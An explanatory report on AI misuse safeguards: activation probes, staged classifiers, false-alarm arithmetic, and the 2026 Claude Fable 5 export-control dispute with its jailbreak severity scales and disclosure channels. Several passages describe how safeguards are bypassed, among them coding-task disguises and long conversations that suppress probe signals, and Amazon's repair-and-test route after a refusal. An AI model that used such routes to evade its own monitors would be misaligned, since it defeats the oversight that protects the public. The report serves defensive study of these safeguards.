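The small classifier still had to process every exchange from scratch. A probe avoids most of this work because it reads activations that the main model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had found that a linear probe could perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

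The probe in the second generation gives each token a score:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations from all layers, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A positive score suggests harm. Because a single odd token can produce a high score, the system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. If it averaged four at a time, scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 would average −1, which converts to a 27% probability of harm. Scores of 3, 4, 5 and 4 would average 4, or a 98% probability. In training, Cunningham's team averaged over 16 tokens. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

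Training the probe is harder than this sum suggests, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to raise its score for those too. The team therefore weighted each token's contribution to the loss by how harmful the probe already judged it:

weight of token t = exp(score of t) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

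If an exchange contains two tokens, with scores of −3 and 3, their weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%. The harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore has almost no effect on training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the token that came closest to raising a false alarm.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on all layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

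Adding a probe can also make the layers less likely to miss the same attacks. When the team compared classifiers' scores on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two text classifiers. This is good evidence that probes and text classifiers make partly different mistakes, though the team measured it on recorded attacks.

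Anthropic argues that internal signals are also harder to manipulate than a model's final answer. That may be true of many attacks, but not all. Chua and colleagues found that disguising a request as a coding task suppressed the harm signal in small models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a long conversation could weaken it. A probe trained on such attacks may still detect them, but an attacker can affect activations by rewording a prompt.

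### What the second generation achieved

The finished system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe to monitor every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange. The final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's. The table compares this system with the earlier ones. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

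| System | Computing cost, relative to the first generation | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The widely quoted 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier. Compared with the first generation, the final system uses about 29 times less compute. Two changes explain most of the last improvement. The small text classifier had accounted for about 77% of the staged system's compute, and the probe reduced that part to almost nothing. The share of traffic sent to the stronger classifier also fell from about 10% to 5.5%. Together, these changes would reduce compute from 27.8% to 27.8% × 0.23 × 0.55, or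 3.5%, which matches the measured figure.

The refusal rate improved less than the headline comparison suggests. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported earlier for the first generation. But when the team ran its own version of the first-generation system on real traffic, that system refused 0.073% of it, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Its rate is still very low, and was measured over a month of real traffic.

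Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They had better conditions than the first group, with rewards of up to $35,000 and sample questions with the grading rubrics.

One discovery is too few to measure an improvement precisely. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four discoveries on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none. The result suggests that the final system is stronger but doesn't prove it.

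The bounty programme also did not include every kind of attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the preceding staged system, using automated tools and substantial effort. AISI researchers have since introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on deployed classifiers. The team also found that software bugs could act as jailbreaks, as in the prototype's test, so a company has to test the whole service as well as the classifier.

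### What other developers use

Other developers also check in stages or read activations, but they differ in what they check first.

| Developer | Subject | First check | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Probe that looks for harm during the exchange | Text classifier |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | Biology | Text classifier that looks only for the topic | More expensive classifier |
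| Google (tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Cyberattacks | Probe on the user's input | Gemini model, when the probe is unsure |
| Reflection AI (Beam) | Cyberattacks | Probe on requests, reasoning, answers and tool use | None in the published tests |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes a fast first classifier that decides only whether content is related to biology. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful aim, so this check should miss few plainly worded requests. However, it sends every student's biology question to the second classifier, which uses more compute, and a request that disguises its topic could still get past it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) includes both blocking safeguards and monitoring among the ways the company protects its models.

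In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed almost every attack in the long prompts. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still about −1. The team selected a probe that uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which would be 10 in this example if the harmful tokens were together.

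| Type of input | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
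| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

When a safeguard relies on a probe's highest score, a longer prompt creates more chances for a false alarm. One variant caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

The selected probe and the text classifier have different strengths, so Kramár's team combined them. The probe classifies the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash handles the rest, about 8% of prompts. The combination had a lower overall error than either one alone, though the margins of error were wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt. The overall error counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company more concerned about missed attacks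 might choose a different setup.

Google has put probes for cyber misuse into its public Gemini products, partly as a result of this work, but a company's use of classifiers is weak evidence of how well they work. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. FAR.AI later found many universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it tested the model through the API, which may not have had the same probes.

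A probe can also monitor an agent over a long session, in which the agent may refuse a harmful request and then do hours of legitimate work. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built such a probe at Reflection AI. It keeps a running summary of the session and scores every token. The team split its training sessions into more than a million separately labeled pieces so that the probe could learn to flag the harmful request but not the refusal that followed.

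With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. The comparison favours the specialised probe because Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model working only from instructions. On single requests outside any session, Kimi K3 and two other text-reading models did better than the probe when the false-positive rate had to be low.

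The probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions and slowed the service by 0.6% when it ran on an extra chip. The team also replayed attacks that had worked against the company's model, Beam. When flagged attacks were counted as blocked, the overall success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of 88 harmful tasks, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to it.

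Timm and colleagues advise that text filters should decode common ciphers and read the earlier conversation. They also see a possible advantage in monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, which attackers may find harder to disguise than its answers. Developers need to train a model to let users dictate the style of its answers, but not of its reasoning.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifiers catch 95 of the harmful ones and flag 0.05% of the rest, or about 5,000 harmless exchanges.

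| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise that share only to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.005% would raise it to 16%, because there would be only about 500 false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.7%, which Google's selected probe had on coding prompts, there would be about 70,000 false alarms.

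An alarm may justify blocking one answer, but it is poor evidence that the user is malicious. If false alarms were spread evenly, someone with 1,000 harmless exchanges would have a 39% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A company that banned people after a single alarm would mostly ban innocent customers.

A company can let either of two classifiers block an exchange. An attack then has to get past both, but either one can also block a harmless exchange by mistake. If each wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless traffic, together they could block up to 0.1%.

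Checking in stages, by contrast, reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, because the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges and the second catches 97% of those, the system blocks the 95 in the example. The two that the first stage missed would get through however good the second stage's stronger classifier was. The first stage therefore has to flag exchanges even on weak suspicion. At Anthropic's rate of 5.5%, it would send 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges to the second stage, and the system would block about 5,000.

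Some topics trigger more false alarms than others. Sharma's team found that refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, and the second generation's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Suppose biologists account for 100,000 of the 10 million exchanges and 4,000 of the 5,000 false alarms. The system would then block 4% of their legitimate exchanges, 80 times the average rate.

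## Safety margins, account monitoring and access control in the Claude Fable 5 case

Every company that runs classifiers has to decide how much harmless work it will block to stop harmful requests. Anthropic chose to block a lot of harmless work when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic withdrew it. The dispute that followed involved all the outer safeguards: classifiers, account monitoring, reporting channels and limits on who can use a model.

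### One model with two levels of access

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Models of this class are very good at finding software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). For this reason, in April Anthropic had given the first such model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to the members of Project Glasswing, a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It gave Mythos 5 to the same group.

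Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Wrongly flagged users are less annoyed than they would be by a refusal, because they still get an answer. An attacker who triggers a classifier gets only what Opus 4.8 can provide.

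Anthropic reported that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect varied greatly between users. A biologist might hardly have been able to use Fable 5, because most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose this broad policy because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. The policy probably explains why Fable 5 answered so few of the rare-disease questions in RareBench.

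Before launch, an outside partner tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests about cyberattacks. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreaks. Anthropic still expected that some universal jailbreaks would exist. Its stated goal was to make them so slow and costly to find that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

### The bypass and the export order

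Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Techzine, the model refused to do a security review of some code with known flaws, but it agreed to repair the code and later wrote test scripts for it. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped establish bug bounties and says she is the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report.

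On June 12, after the government learned of the report, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS notes that the government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before. On June 26, the government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

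The government had reason to worry because only safeguards separated the public model from one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and what the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner" had bypassed them. According to CNAS, the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Officials had to act before they knew the method's limits. If it had also worked on harder targets, anyone could have used some of the model's strongest hacking abilities.

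Anthropic accepted that the method got past a safeguard but argued that it gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

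Moussouris went further and said that no jailbreak had occurred. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work, since security professionals find, fix and test flaws every day. She joined more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders in an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. She also argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to open-weight and Chinese models that the order didn't cover.

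Part of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. If a jailbreak is any wording that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, Amazon's method was one, because Anthropic acknowledges that it had set the safeguards to block such work. If a jailbreak must give an attacker something dangerous, the reported examples probably don't qualify.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that those examples were low-risk. It is weaker evidence about the method, because a method that exposes easy flaws in one piece of code might expose difficult ones in another. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in how the risk was judged. It reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This support is notable because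 CAISI is part of the department that had issued the order, but the public account of it comes from Anthropic.

People who were glad to see the case end also criticized how the government handled it. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### The new classifier and the safety margin

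Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do against someone who studied it and changed the technique. The later FAR.AI tests, which Fable 5 withstood, also used only fixed attacks.

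Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though its announcement gives no figure for the increase.

Many of these false positives are deliberate. A safety margin consists of probably harmless requests that a company sets its classifier to block so that the classifier is less likely to miss harmful ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's guide to the cyber classifiers divides requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

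| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
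| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, security training | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A wider margin also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score by 30 points. A company with a narrow margin blocks scores above 70, and one with a wide margin blocks scores above 40.

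| Request | Score | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a program that keeps crashing | 10 | allowed | allowed |
| Check code for a well-known flaw | 50 | allowed | blocked |
| Write a working exploit | 90 | blocked | blocked |
| Write the same exploit, with a jailbreak | 60 | allowed | blocked |

The wide margin stops the jailbreak in this example, but it also blocks requests from people who want to make their own code safer. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 60 points would get past both margins.

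Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of jailbreak that are less serious than universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets a probably harmless request past the safety margin, and a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. A wide margin blocks more harmless tasks, and getting the model to do any of them technically bypasses a safeguard. Wide margins therefore tend to produce more reports of minor jailbreaks, which makes the number of reported jailbreaks a poor measure of danger.

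By September, Anthropic had changed what it blocked. It expected Claude Fable 5.1 to produce significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers are more likely to need those searches.

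Less than three months after the export order, the public could use a more capable model to look for flaws in source code, which is much the same kind of work as in most of Amazon's examples. This fits Anthropic's claim that the work was low-risk, but other companies' models had also improved by then, which reduced what an attacker could gain from this one.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

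In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

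Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to find its level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The highest score is for work at the level of a cybersecurity expert, or help that makes experts much faster, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
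- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find can score zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the weakness.

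Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. The same jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, would have received a more severe rating because it would have given an attacker something new.

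If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the method in the Amazon report would probably also be rated CJS-0, even if it were easy to find and use. The scale therefore favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. The scale's rule is sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers only what they already have does little extra harm. But the rating depends on whether reviewers have tested the technique on hard enough tasks, and a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has a reason not to test them thoroughly.

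CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier, as a guide for the US government. They overlap with Anthropic's but aren't identical.

| Question | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gains, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different requests or tasks does it work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one subject or across several |
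| Does it still work in long conversations and agentic tasks? | None | Depth |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | None |

Depth is a useful addition for cybersecurity, where a serious attack usually takes many steps. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may still fail at a later step. Anthropic's draft covers this only indirectly, by noting that a broader technique is more likely to work on every step. CNAS doesn't provide a scoring formula, so two officials could score the same jailbreak on its axes and reach different conclusions.

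CNAS also recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and assess its severity. The government would then choose a response, from requesting a fix to having the model withdrawn. In June, such a process could have allowed Fable 5 to be compared with weaker models before the order instead of after it.

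In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It is in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for ordinary software vulnerabilities. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale considers what capability a jailbreak adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. The scale is still only a proposal, but it has a better chance of becoming a shared standard because the Forum includes competing companies.

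### Reporting jailbreaks

A severity scale is useful only if people can report the jailbreaks they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have nowhere safe to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must be admitted to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need the company's permission to reveal a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

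Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a record that a company knew about a danger could later help show that it was negligent.

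After Fable 5 was withdrawn, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

Attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept limits on sharing full prompts and harmful answers. But they think researchers should be able to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert all affected companies and governments at the same time, and publish how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since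 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would benefit from better channels. However, the restrictions the article criticises are in the companies' published terms, so readers can judge them for themselves.

### Monitoring accounts

Reporting programmes attract people who want weaknesses fixed, but providers can also catch people who want to exploit them by monitoring accounts for patterns of behaviour over time. Someone searching for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and those failures may trigger alerts even if the final prompt doesn't. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that got past two deployed classifier systems. The institute recommends looking for patterns across requests as well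 as checking each one.

Several alarms are much better evidence of misuse than one. With a uniform false-positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user may well trigger one false alarm in 1,000 exchanges, but the chance of five or more is only about one in 6,000. However, a biologist with a false-positive rate of 4% would trigger about 40 over the same number of exchanges.

To ban people fairly, a provider needs to look at what they asked as well as how many alarms their requests triggered. Dozens of variations on one blocked request suggest that the user is looking for a jailbreak, but someone who asks 40 different questions about cell cultures may be a biologist at work. Even a justified ban does little to stop someone who can easily open another account or split a task across several accounts.

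Looking for patterns usually requires keeping records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' conversations. One reason it gave was attacks that operate across many requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

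The policy is a drawback for customers such as hospitals and law firms, which may not want another company to keep their data at all. In September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This could protect privacy better, but without stored conversations, a human reviewer may find it harder to check whether an alarm was justified.

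### Access for verified users

A security tester and a criminal can send the same request, so a provider can't tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The provider can find this out only by checking the user.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved organisations weaker safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to extend the program to Mythos-class models. A separate programme relaxes the biology safeguards for approved researchers. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

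Another approach is to give users a model's results without letting them write its instructions. Claude Security, a product for business customers, uses Mythos 5 to search a customer's code, then lists the flaws and suggests patches, which a person must approve. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. This approach reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker with a copy of someone else's code might still benefit from a list of its flaws.

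Identity checks also let a provider block only certain users in an emergency. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to shut out Americans as well because it couldn't tell them apart. Techzine reported that the company was preparing to verify users' identities. Criminals can still steal verified accounts, however, and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than large companies do.

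### Open-weight models

All of these protections depend on a provider that runs the model and can change how it works. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them all out. AISI points out that the developer loses these controls permanently, because it can't recall the copies. Legitimate users also benefit from this permanence, because nobody can withdraw the model overnight, as happened to Fable 5's customers.

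Resistance to jailbreaks matters much less once a model's parameters are public. CAISI, part of NIST, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found signs that it might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

The next version, GLM-5.3, extended this problem to advanced hacking. Its developer, Z.ai, released the parameters after a two-week delay in which approved security partners evaluated the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic,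 a competitor of Z.ai. They acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

GLM-5.3 appeared about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that time, the members of Project Glasswing used Anthropic's model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Restricting access gave defenders a head start, but it couldn't permanently keep attackers from getting similar capabilities. An open-weight model of this strength also changes the severity ratings of other models' jailbreaks. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that enables nothing beyond what GLM-5.3 can do would now provide little or no capability gain.

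Researchers are working on protections that stay in the model's parameters. One is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. This leaves the model with much less to reveal if someone removes its refusals, which only stop it from sharing what it knows. An attacker would have to find the missing material and either train the model on it or include it in a prompt. Filtering suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. It suits hacking much less well, because attackers rely on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful to everyone else.

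Developers can also try to train a model to resist tampering. They simulate an attacker who retrains the model to restore a harmful ability, then adjust the model's parameters so that the retraining works less well. This is adversarial training against parameter changes instead of disguised requests, and it has a similar weakness, because a real attacker may use a different method or train for longer than the simulated one. Ordinary safety training offers little protection against retraining, which can also undo stronger methods such as HARC.
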